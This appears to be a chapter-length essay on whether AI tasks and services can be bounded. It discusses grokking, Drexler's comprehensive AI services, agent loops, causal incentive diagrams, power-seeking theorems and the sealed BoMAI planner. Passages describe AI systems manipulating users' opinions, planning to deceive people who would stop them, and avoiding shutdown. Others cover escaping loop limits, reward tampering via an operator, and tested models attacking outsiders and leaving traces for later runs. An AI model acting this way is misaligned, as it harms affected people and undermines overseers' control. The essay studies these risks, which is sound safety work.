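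### When search doesn't help

These arguments assume that search copes well with new situations, but it does so only if the system knows its options, predicts their consequences accurately and scores those consequences sensibly. A car that plans its braking with a model of dry roads may brake too late on ice, while a car that follows the crude rule "keep well back" may stop in time. Search can even make a model's errors worse, because it picks the option with the best predicted result, which may be the one the model overrates most.

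A large collection of heuristics may be enough for many tasks. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained may be an example, unless it learned some look-ahead internally. But heuristics can't replace search in every task. For example, suppose a two-player game starts from a random string of letters. In each turn, a player adds A or B, and a scrambling function turns the result into a new string with no visible relation to the old one. The first player wins if the string after ten turns begins with a 1 in binary. No known rule of thumb would help, and a table covering every starting string would be too large to store, but a search only has to check $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sequences of moves.

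Most real tasks have more regularity than this game and are harder to predict than chess. Training on them may produce a mixture of heuristics, stored facts and occasional search, without one clear internal objective. This would make the system's behaviour harder to predict in new situations, whether or not the system counts as a learned optimiser.

### From memorising to a general method

Experiments on learned search are difficult because researchers can't easily tell when a network is searching. Arithmetic offers a simpler test of a related choice, between storing answers and learning a method. In *modular addition*, a network adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face, for example, $p = 12$ and 10 + 3 gives 1. Researchers train the network on some of the possible pairs and test it on the rest, which it can get right only if it has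 learned a general method instead of storing the training answers.

Both networks can only output one of $p$ numbers, so neither is open-ended in means. But the experiments show what can determine whether training produces a lookup table or something more general when both get a perfect training score.

Sometimes a network first memorises its training data and later learns to generalise. It gets every training pair right early on but fails the test, then starts to pass after much more training on the same data. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to competition between two kinds of *circuit*, or internal mechanism, one that memorises and one that generalises.

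Their account depends on *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters. If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{fit}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Even when every training answer is right, the first term falls if the network becomes more confident, but this usually takes larger parameters, which increase the second term. A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces the same confidence with smaller parameters, so training can lower the total by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one. Grokking happens if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but takes longer to learn, so the network memorises first and switches to the general circuit later.

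The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for almost every new example, while a general circuit already gives the right answer. Memorising is more efficient with very few examples, but the general circuit becomes more efficient once the dataset passes what Varma and colleagues call the *critical dataset size*.

The experiments testing this used small transformers with $p = 113$, which gives 12,769 possible pairs. Some networks were trained on random answers, which could only be memorised. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence, whereas networks using the general method did not.

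The theory also led Varma and colleagues to predict a surprising effect, which they call *ungrokking*. They took networks that had learned the general method from the full dataset and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, the networks lost the general method and failed on the pairs they no longer saw. The networks saw no new examples, so new material can't have displaced what they had learned. The strength of the weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy, as the theory predicted. The result also held on further tasks. Close to the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs partly succeeded on the test, as they might if the two circuits were evenly matched.

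Training on the same task, with the same perfect score on the training examples, can produce either a lookup table or a general method, depending on how many examples remain in the data. A network can also lose an ability it already has if later training no longer favours it.

### Later tests of the explanation

Grokking also occurs without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues regard as the biggest limitation of their account. They suspect that gradient descent, the usual training method, has a similar bias. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their parameters grew. This is evidence against the claim that parameters must shrink for grokking to happen. It is weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation, which compares the parameters two circuits need for the same confidence, because without weight decay both confidence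 and parameters can keep rising.

Speed seems to matter as well as efficiency. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division, using half of the possible pairs. They estimated that these networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For $p = 113$, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, so a network with roughly 55,000 parameters should be able to memorise them. Yet somewhat larger networks still learned the general method without first memorising, rather than grokking.

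Song and Ye explain this as a race between generalising and memorising. They measured how long each network took to learn division and how long it took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information. Small networks generalised before they could have memorised. Larger networks memorised much faster, so they memorised first and generalised later. In their fitted formula, a dataset that fills half of a network's capacity takes about 3,100 passes to memorise, and one that fills a tenth takes about 37. The network size at which the two times are equal tracks the size at which grokking begins, though with a consistent offset. The measured time to generalise may also include some memorising.

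This suggests that extra capacity can make a network more likely to memorise answers, at least for a while. A developer who stopped training a large network as soon as its training score was perfect would get one that had memorised the answers, while a smaller network might already have learned the general method.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) compares several influences across 297 runs that grokked. The share of the possible data used for training had the steepest effect on when generalisation began, and weight decay was the next most important influence. In the fitted formula, doubling the weight decay cuts the time to generalisation by about 36%. Because the formula covers only runs that eventually generalised, it can't be used to predict whether a new run will.

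These studies disagree about the mechanism, but in all of them the outcome depends on features of training that the task description "add these numbers" doesn't mention. The studies cover very small networks and tasks with one exact rule. Varma and colleagues note that their sharp transition requires two groups of circuits with none in between. A language model learning spelling, grammar and arithmetic together probably has many intermediate circuits, so its training may be harder to divide into memorising and general stages.

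### The clock and the pizza

A network that learns a general method may not learn the one its designers expect. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 59 and reported two main algorithms. Both place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

The *clock* algorithm adds the two angles and reads the answer from the total. The *pizza* algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and works out which slice it falls in. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the slice identifies the sum. The method works poorly when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

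The scores that the algorithms give to a possible answer $c$ differ by one factor:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, and $w$ sets the spacing around the circle. The extra factor is near zero when $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other on the circle. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one are closer together on another. One pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right when restricted to a single circle and 91.4% with three.

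Zhong and colleagues varied how freely a network could use attention to combine its inputs. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, which requires multiplication, while those with weak attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention to favour the clock. All the networks in this comparison scored perfectly on the test, so their scores didn't show which algorithm they had learned. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers used clearly circular arrangements, and among deeper ones the share was about 6% to 12%.

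McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed the contrast in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one strategy, which approximates the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets one recover a number from several of its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network picks the one that appears in every group.

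In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied 703 trained networks of four designs and found almost no difference between those with fixed attention and those with adjustable attention. They also examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock, and found the same disc-shaped arrangement as in pizza networks. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They did find a difference in networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of already added or mixed by attention. These networks arranged the numbers on a doughnut-shaped surface.

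The two critical papers share most of their authors, so they don't independently confirm each other, but 703 networks are much better evidence than a few chosen examples. The claim that attention selects between two separate algorithms now looks weak. Good evidence remains that a design choice can change how a network represents a fixed task. Whether that counts as a different algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description of an algorithm includes. For example, two programs can share a strategy but store their data differently.

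### Narrow tasks for broadly trained systems

Many people who give an AI system a narrow task use a general model instead of training a new solver. The model has already been through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict a very large and varied body of text, and they then give it instructions or a little further training. So even a task with a single instance may be handled by a solver trained on an enormous number of instances.

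In the toy model, $N$ is the number of instances in the system's training. If training covered 200 instances, the system in the earlier example can perform 100 bits of search. It keeps that capacity when it is later given one small job, although training on that job alone would have produced only half a bit. Because the variety in the training data shaped the solver, the narrowness of its current task is weak evidence about what it can do. This is an inference from the model and from how developers build these systems, and none of the experiments above tested it.

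The content of the data may also matter. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that tasks involving people are more likely to produce learned optimisers, because people often pursue goals and a system that can reason about this may be able to reuse the same machinery for its own optimisation. They extend the point to human-produced data, which would include most pretraining text. This speculative argument applies to a language model that controls a heater, but not to a table of heater settings.

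A broadly trained system won't necessarily use its most general method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding showed. Pretraining may give a system a general planner that it doesn't use for simple requests. A test on ordinary mornings might then show only stored responses, though the system might use its planner when the heater failed.

Further training on the narrow task could also remove some general abilities, as ungrokking did in small networks. But those networks trained with weight decay on a much smaller dataset until their performance settled. It is unclear whether a short period of further training would do the same to a large language model. Good performance on the narrow task wouldn't show whether the general abilities remained, because a model could perform well with or without them. A developer who hoped to prevent learned optimisation by restricting tasks would therefore have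 to restrict the pretraining data as well, and give up much of what makes a general model useful.

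## Can a general system be confined to bounded services?

A developer could also limit the jobs a system does without limiting its general abilities. The engineer Eric Drexler argued for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagines *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do particular tasks for a client, including building new services. Together they could do whatever a single general agent could. Each would deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and being extremely good at its task wouldn't give it goals beyond that task.

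### Task, development and running system

Drexler draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a system's intelligence places almost no restriction on what it ultimately aims for. People often cite it to warn that a brilliant system could have a terrible goal, but it also allows such a system to have a small one. Bostrom also argued that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with so many goals. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. For example, a larger data centre next year would not help a system whose goal ends with the current sentence.

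Drexler reports a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that shows why a short task isn't enough. The goal of playing the best possible game of chess is narrow, yet turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery would serve it. The game ends, as the filling of the cauldron does, but more effort can always improve the result a little. Drexler's answer is to make the objective penalize resource use, as the charge for buckets did. His definition therefore depends heavily on the words "bounded resources".

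Drexler also applies his claim to development. If developers penalise size and computing time when they optimise a system, he expects abilities that don't help with the task to disappear, because they add to the penalty without improving performance. A racing car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. He adds that development is itself a bounded task, since designing a translator with given machines in a reasonable time requires no open-ended activity in the world.

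Cost can also favour a general model, since one may be cheaper than fifty specialised models if the fifty would have to learn much of the same material. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, observes that people reuse most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, and thinks merging services that need similar faculties would be more efficient.

Finally, the running system can be a fixed piece of software that no longer learns once developers release it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks this does not address the usual worry. In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah points out that a trained policy with access to external memory could still plan while it runs. The Sokoban agent planned while it played, so a fixed program can still search. If it can also write notes for itself, its later behaviour may depend on them.

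### What translation keeps within bounds

Drexler often returns to translation because the output is only text, but doing it superbly takes wide knowledge of the world. A translator may need to recognise a cricket metaphor, a chemical procedure and an insult phrased as a compliment. One Google system he discusses handled 12 language pairs nearly as well as the single-pair versions, with 278 million parameters, no more than a single-pair version used. Its developers didn't need a formal definition of translation, because the training data, scoring and resource limits defined the task. These limits come from how developers trained the system and connected it to the world, not from the user who types "translate this letter".

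A general system's effort can still be bounded fairly well. A network that uses a fixed amount of computation for each word can't use more. A system that can redraft and check its work can, so it needs the penalty for effort that Drexler includes. Without one, a translation system that aimed to be as certain as possible of every word would have the same reason to continue as the broom.

Whether the system's means are bounded depends, as with email, on how we describe its options. The set of all texts under 1,000 words is easy to define, but nobody could list everything that such a text might lead a reader to do. Suppose the system translates letters between two companies negotiating a sale. It could keep the talks going by making a refusal sound slightly warmer. That would be a mistake if its training rewarded faithful translation, but a good move if it rewarded completed sales.

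Drexler analyses a similar choice for AI systems that give advice. Write $A$ for the event that the client follows advice $d$, and $V$ for the value of what happens, counting ignored advice as worth nothing. An adviser that training rewards for results will maximise

$$P(A \mid d)\; E[V \mid A, d],$$

so it gains by being persuasive. Drexler proposes rewarding only the second factor, the expected result if the client does follow the advice. Suppose an honest plan is worth 10 and the client would follow it half the time, while an exaggerated plan is worth 6 and the client would follow it 95% of the time. The exaggerated plan wins on results, by 5.7 to 5, but the honest plan wins on Drexler's measure, by 10 to 6. He expects competition to favour persuasive systems anyway if developers measure success by demand. His measure also places no limit on how much a plan changes once somebody carries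 it out.

A task's effects aren't bounded just because the task is translation. The same translator could mistranslate a poem, which may only annoy its reader, or an instruction that goes straight to the controls of a chemical plant, which may start a fire.

### One architecture with many abilities

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, doubts that designers can easily limit a general system by subject. Such a system doesn't have separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't set the two abilities at different levels. Both may come from the same architecture. A workable limit would have to follow divisions that exist inside the system, and finding them requires a good understanding of its subprocesses.

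Some of Drexler's own evidence supports this. In Google's multilingual system, sentences with the same meaning had similar internal encodings regardless of language. He also expected the best translators to share expertise between subjects such as chemistry and mathematics, with soft boundaries that serve efficiency but don't restrict any part. But he thought a system would reliably lack abilities far from its task, such as vehicle guidance in a translator. Today's language models translate, write code and plan journeys with a single set of parameters.

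Ngo's main objection is that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He gives writing his own essay as an example of a task that is hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he can't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. Shah also expects collections of services to come first, but he expects a single system trained end to end to eventually outperform them at most tasks.

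Since language models appeared, Drexler has replied that general capabilities can support focused roles. A developer can turn one general model into a medical assistant or a code reviewer through further training and instructions, and the focused version may be cheaper and more reliable. He goes further in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, writing that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

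This answers Ngo better than it answers Yudkowsky. Focused services can compete if they all draw on a strong general model. But a role affects what the model usually does, and Yudkowsky's objection concerns what it is able to do. In AISI's tests, for example, stating the scope more clearly prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outsiders, but the model was still capable of them. A narrow interface limits the system more firmly. If a translator can only send text to a human editor, it can't place an order itself, however much it knows about purchasing.

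### From single jobs to long projects

Many valuable tasks take longer than translating a letter. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares (2023) claims that AI systems' weakness at long projects and their lack of behaviour that looks like wanting are more or less the same fact. If he is right, a service that could run a year-long engineering project would also act as though it wanted the project to succeed. A counter-argument on the same page is that a system may be equally good at working out which action would maximise either of two quantities, so it isn't clear that the system wants either.

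Drexler would divide up the long project. Soares had warned that a system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that cancer research consists of many jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments and comparing proposals. Separate systems could do these while people oversee the spending and the clinical work, as law and regulation already require.

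Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asks why somebody couldn't connect a plan-making service to a plan-executing one and give them internet access. The planner would still do a single bounded job, but its plan for curing cancer might include deceiving anyone who would stop it. Shah replies that the dangerous subgoals are then "one level up", in the plan instead of the planner, where people can read them. He also thinks it should be easier at that level to ask for a plan that follows the ordinary meaning of a request, though he admits he can't really say why. Shah's reply depends on somebody reading the plan, but in Dai's scenario the builder has removed the human-readable step to save time. Ngo similarly expects the desire for efficiency to push people out of the process.

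Not every combination of services raises this problem. Peter McCluskey, another commenter, says that a self-driving car, a translation program, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover don't sound dangerous together, although he spent only a few minutes trying to think of a risk and would like better evidence. Unlike Dai's example, his don't include a planner that chooses what the other services do next or a way to carry out its plans.

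### A loop with no stopping point

An online shop might use three services. In each round, a planning service reads the shop's records and suggests one next step, a coding service makes one change to the website, and a purchasing service buys one thing for up to £50. Each job ends after ten minutes. The owner then adds a short program that saves the results and starts another round, repeating until the planning service can't suggest anything that would raise sales.

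A planner can nearly always suggest something, so the loop can keep running. At one round every half hour, it runs 48 times a day, so in 30 days it can make 1,440 purchases and spend £72,000. If each round can spend at most $b$, then $n$ rounds can spend at most $nb$, but none of the services limits $n$. The services are the same as before, but the program that joins them, which may be only a few lines long, has no stopping point.

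If the loop merely repeats, it resembles the sphex wasp, which can go on all day without rating any plans. It becomes open-ended in effort when the planner compares plans that run across many rounds. Suppose a discount would earn £30 at once, while a mailing list would cost £50 and then earn £5 in each of the next hundred rounds. The discount is better over the current round, but the mailing list nets £450 over the whole run. Buying more computing power or making the loop harder to switch off might also increase earnings over the whole run. Ngo raises this worry about an overseer that combines many services. He accepts that many services could be naturally short-sighted, but thinks the overseer would probably need arbitrarily long training episodes to learn to carry out and monitor complex plans.

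The owner could try to limit the loop in several places.

| Limit | What it restricts | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| £50 per purchase | Each payment | The loop makes 1,440 payments in a month |
| An instruction to the planner to spend no more than £500 | What the planner usually proposes | The records omit an earlier purchase, so the planner miscounts |
| A counter that stops the loop after ten rounds | The length of this loop | The coding service schedules a second loop on the web server |
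| £500 in the only account the services can use | All their spending | The services make changes that cost nothing, such as emailing customers |

A limit covers the whole run only if every round must pass through it and the services cannot change it. The prepaid account does this for money, and the owner would need something similar for messages and website changes. A formal guarantee would have to cover all of these channels. Even then, a planner with a long horizon would rate a plan with a larger budget more highly. Making it judge only the current round would remove that preference, but the owner would lose investments like the mailing list.

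Services may not keep a short horizon if developers train them together. Another commenter on Shah's summary suggests passing error signals from one service back to another, so that each learns to work with the rest. Shah broadly agrees that this could happen, and expects the services' shared representations to become harder for people to interpret. If the training also rewarded results over the whole run, it could teach the planner to favour steps whose benefits come many rounds later, even though each of its jobs still ended after ten minutes.

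Drexler accepts much of this. He says that people could combine services into complex agents, that agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it, and that there is no sharp boundary between agents and other systems. He thinks agents deliberately built to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, pose a particularly difficult problem.

### Long-running agents in 2025 and 2026

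Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, reports that AI systems with many components have become dominant and that orchestration, the work of coordinating them, has become central. He sees "agentic" workflows as organising task-focused behaviour. This fits the services model, in which many components work together. But the shop's services were task-focused too, and their loop still had no end. Whether a workflow stops depends on the orchestration, so the trend he describes makes orchestration more important.

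Within a single job, an agent may also plan, act and read the results many times in a loop. The job may be one that would take a skilled person hours, like some of those METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if we call such a job one bounded service, we know little about how the agent behaves while doing it.

Separate jobs can also become connected. In AISI's July exercise, later runs of Mythos 5 used what an earlier run had left behind. Drexler argues that developers can easily prevent AI systems from colluding if the systems are diverse, keep no memory between jobs and know different things. The Mythos 5 runs didn't meet the first two conditions, because they were all runs of one model and later runs could find what an earlier one had left. To keep the attempts separate, someone would have had to remove whatever each attempt left where the next could find it. A time limit on each attempt wouldn't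 have been enough.

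## When does a task's set-up bound every system that performs it?

Removing what each AISI attempt left behind would have kept the attempts separate for any model, without anyone needing to know how Mythos 5 chooses its actions. This would have been an *every-solver guarantee*, a limit that holds for all solvers in a stated class. It is reasonable to call a task itself bounded when it has such a guarantee, because the limit still holds when the solver changes.

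### Closed interfaces

The broom at the sluice gate and the agents that attacked outsiders took actions that were possible even though their instructions ruled them out or didn't mention them. A set-up can instead make the permitted actions the only possible ones. In logical chess, for example, a program plays inside a simulation that accepts one legal move per turn and ignores everything else. A lookup table, a random number generator and a general planner that knows about bribery can all make the same moves there. The limit doesn't depend on what the solver knows, what it prefers or how it learned to play.

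The set-up lets us reason about sequences of outputs instead of policies. If a solver has $N$ possible outputs at each of $T$ steps, it can produce at most $N^T$ sequences. In the office with the email disconnected, a system that sets the heater to on or off once a minute from midnight to nine can produce $2^{540}$ sequences. An engineer can't test each one but can establish facts about them all, for example that the room never gets warmer than it would with the heater on all night. Facts like this bound a solver's effects as well as its means. The engineer has to think of the right facts, though, because a heater that can safely run all night might still catch fire if the system switches it on and off every minute.

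The guarantee holds only if no other outputs exist. In the chess example, the software has to check each move before anything else acts on it. If the checker mishandles very long text, a solver might be able to run its own commands. The time a solver takes to move is also an output, unless the software releases moves on a fixed schedule. So are the heat and radio waves that every computer gives off. The evolved oscillators showed that an unplanned physical connection can affect the result.

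Finally, somebody usually reads the output. A player who makes 40 moves, with about 30 legal choices each time, can convey up to $40 \times \log_2 30 \approx 196$ bits, enough for 24 letters in an eight-bit code. A program could in principle spell out a short message this way, though it would play terribly and the reader would have to know the code. If the simulation reports only a win, draw or loss, the reader gets at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. That leaves very little room to influence anyone, but it is also useless to someone who wants to study the game.

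The same trade-off is worse for systems that write text, such as the translator, because a guarantee about the text's effects must also cover what readers will do in response.

### When a system has no reason to affect something

If we can't stop a system from influencing its readers, we might at least make sure it gains nothing by doing so. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) analyse this in *Agent Incentives* using *causal influence diagrams*, which have nodes for the system's decision, its *utility* (the score it is supposed to maximise) and other variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and arrows into the decision show what the system observes. A *directed path* is a route that follows the arrows.

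The main example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for every click. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by influencing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to match posts to the user's interests, but not to change the user's opinions to get more clicks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system can show ten calm posts or ten angry ones. With their original opinions, the user would click on four of the calm posts or three of the angry ones. But the angry posts make the user angrier, and an angrier user clicks on six of them. The best policy is therefore to show the angry posts.

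To find out whether changing the user's opinions helps the system, imagine showing the angry posts to someone with the opinions that calm posts would have left them with. Clicks fall from six to three, so the effect on opinions matters to the score. Write $U$ for utility, $o$ for what the system observes, and $U_{X_d}$ for the utility if the variable $X$ took the value that decision $d$ would have given it, while everything else followed from the decision actually made. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some $d$ gives

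$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,].$$

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path

$$\text{decision} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow X \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow \text{utility}.$$

There is no incentive without a path, because the system can't change $X$ if no path leads from the decision to $X$, and changing $X$ can't change the score if no path leads from $X$ to utility. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), which presents an earlier version of the framework, explains that the definition covers only variables the system can influence because an incentive is supposed to help predict behaviour. For example, the user's original opinions affect clicks, but no choice of posts can change them.

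A path proves less than its absence does, because it means only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would create an incentive, and the real numbers may not. In the office, a path runs from the planner's email through the neighbours' meeting and the connecting door to the temperature at nine. The diagram therefore allows an incentive to move the meeting, but it doesn't show whether the incentive is strong, or whether it exists at all if the door is well insulated.

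### The redesigned recommender

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the score, so the path is broken. In the example, the system now shows the calm posts, because they have four predicted clicks and the angry posts have three.

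The redesign removes the recommender's incentive to change opinions, but the recommender can still change them. Suppose another user would click on five of the angry posts even with their original opinions. The redesigned system shows them the angry posts, because five is more than four, and the user gets angrier. Everitt and colleagues say their definition does not cover such side effects. The recommender is therefore not bounded in its effects, even though it has no incentive to influence opinions.

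The result also depends on a correct diagram. If the company retrains its prediction model every month on clicks from users whose opinions have already changed, the diagram needs a new path from the posts through those opinions to later predictions. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model has to predict what the *original* user would click on, and suggest training it on how each post would do if offered individually. They also note that designers often know many of the causal links because they built them. That is more plausible for a reward formula than for the ways a post might affect people.

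The definition also concerns optimal policies, and a trained recommender is rarely optimal. Part of the result still holds, because without a path no policy, however poor, can improve its score by changing the variable. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) makes the general point that an agent never gains utility from intervening on something with no directed path to utility. But a policy may still change opinions even though doing so can't raise its score. A recommender trained for years on real clicks could keep provoking people after the company changed the reward, or its internal objective could differ from the score in the diagram.

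### One option against three

A diagram shows whether a particular score gives a system a reason to influence something. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) looks more broadly at what optimal policies would do across many different scores in the same environment. It uses *Markov decision processes*, models in which each action leads to a new state with known probabilities and each state gives a reward.

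Suppose a robot is at a fork. One way leads to a dock, where it switches off permanently. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, and it can settle permanently in any of them. The robot maximises its average reward in the long run, so only the final state matters. Each of the four final states gets a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the optimal robot takes the corridor with probability

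$$\frac{3}{1+3} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

With 99 rooms, the probability would be 99%. Most of the states that could be best are ones the robot can reach only by staying on, so it doesn't have to dislike being switched off for this result to hold.

The calculation depends on how far ahead the robot looks. If it considered only the next step, it would compare the reward at the dock with the reward in the corridor and choose each one half the time.

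Turner and colleagues also have a version that doesn't need a probability distribution. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the final states in $4! = 24$ ways. The dock gets the highest reward in six of these, and a room gets it in the other 18. Their general theorems show that at least as many of the rearranged rewards favour the larger set of options as the smaller one, provided the environment has the right structure, which roughly means that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one.

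They define a state's *power* as the average reward an optimal policy could get from there, across many reward functions. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the dock has a power of 1/2 and the corridor has a power of 3/4, which is the highest of three draws, on average. Seeking power in this sense is not always optimal. In one of their small environments, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for most of them.

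These theorems are about most rewards, not any particular one, so they don't show that the fork makes the task open-ended. If the designer gives a reward of 1 at the dock and 0 everywhere else, every optimal robot goes to the dock. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good rewards rather than random ones, but add that these may be hard to specify. The theorems also cover only finite environments that the system can observe completely, and Turner and colleagues don't claim to have proved that real AI systems will seek power.

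### From optimal policies to retargetable ones

In the same environment, a lookup table with the single entry "fork: go to the dock" would never enter the corridor, whatever the rewards, so the tendency to keep options open must depend partly on the solver. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) identifies the relevant property as retargetability. A decision-maker with adjustable parameters, such as the rewards, is *retargetable* from the dock to the corridor if, whenever its parameters lead it to the dock, some rearrangement of them would lead it to the corridor instead.

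If every setting that leads to the dock has $n$ rearrangements that lead to the corridor, and none of these overlap, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the corridor as to the dock. For a robot that picks the highest reward, $n$ is 3, because the dock's reward can be swapped with that of any of the three rooms. This again gives the 18 to 6 split, without assuming that the robot is optimal in general.

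Other ways of choosing give different results at the same fork. The table uses independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| How the robot chooses | Probability of taking the corridor |
|---|---|
| Goes to the state with the highest reward | 75% |
| Goes to the state with the lowest reward | 75% |
| Picks one of the four final states at random | 75% |
| Picks one of the two ways at random | 50% |
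| Accepts the dock if its reward is above 0.5, otherwise looks for a room above 0.5, and docks if it finds none | 44% |
| Follows a stored instruction to dock | 0% |
| Follows a stored instruction to enter the second room | 100% |

A robot that seeks the worst outcome takes the corridor as often as one that seeks the best, so the 75% comes from the number of options rather than from seeking the best outcome. The robot that checks the dock first, a kind of satisficer, is not retargetable in the required sense, because if all four rewards are above 0.5, it docks however we rearrange them. A stored instruction can also make a robot take the corridor every time, so a fixed table is safe only if it contains the right entry.

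Turner and Tadepalli write that "Retargetability is a property of the policy training process", and illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player starts in a room containing a key and can find a sword a few rooms away. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for keys, swords and other items will make it leave. In the same game, with the same possible rewards, an algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay for the key if the key is worth more, and leave for the sword if their values are swapped.

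The earlier theorems assumed an optimal solver and identified environments that would lead it to keep its options open. The later result still requires an environment with more options on one side, but it also places a condition on the solver, whose choice among those options must change when its parameters change. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive training methods will be more retargetable, because people value methods they can use for many purposes. A general planner that does different things when given different instructions is probably retargetable to some degree, whereas the office's table of heater settings isn't.

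The result still doesn't predict what the planner will do with one particular instruction. Most settings might lead to the corridor while the manager's leads to the dock. The theorem also applies differently depending on whether the solver is retargetable over immediate actions or over final outcomes. The first is like a robot that turns its wheel at random, and the second is like one that drives to a random destination. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions alone less worrying but also less useful.

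A closed interface can bound every system that performs a task, however retargetable the system is. If somebody bricks up the corridor, every robot either goes to the dock or stays at the fork. But many useful tasks need some of the options in the corridor.

### A general planner in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a planner called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The design tries to remove the planner's reasons to use its abilities outside a room, without limiting the abilities themselves. BoMAI is *myopic*, meaning that it chooses actions only for the reward they bring in the current session, or *episode*.

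BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the computer first ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to 0. A time limit ends the episode if the operator doesn't. The operator can then leave, and the door locks again before the next episode.

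BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after the operator leaves. By then, it has received all the reward it was choosing actions to maximize. Gaining money or influence outside would help it in later episodes, but it doesn't factor those episodes into its choices. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, no path runs from its decision through the outside world to the current episode's reward. The online shop's planner lacked this limit because it compared plans by what they would earn over many rounds.

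Inside the room, BoMAI is supposed to be as capable as possible. It considers many *world-models*, programs that predict the observation and reward that will follow each action. It updates their probabilities with new evidence and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes, a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions instead, and BoMAI learns from the results. It asks for the mentor less and less often, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

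### A correct diagram and a mistaken belief

The room gives BoMAI no real reason to affect the outside world, but BoMAI might believe that it has one. Cohen and colleagues consider two world-models. In one, the reward is whatever the operator types. In the other, it is whatever number the computer's memory contains, which somebody could later raise by tampering. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models have predicted every reward correctly, so ordinary experience can't show which is correct. An agent that used the second model might try to trick the operator into arranging the tampering after the operator leaves the room. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a "nice" diagram doesn't by itself guarantee "nice" behaviour.

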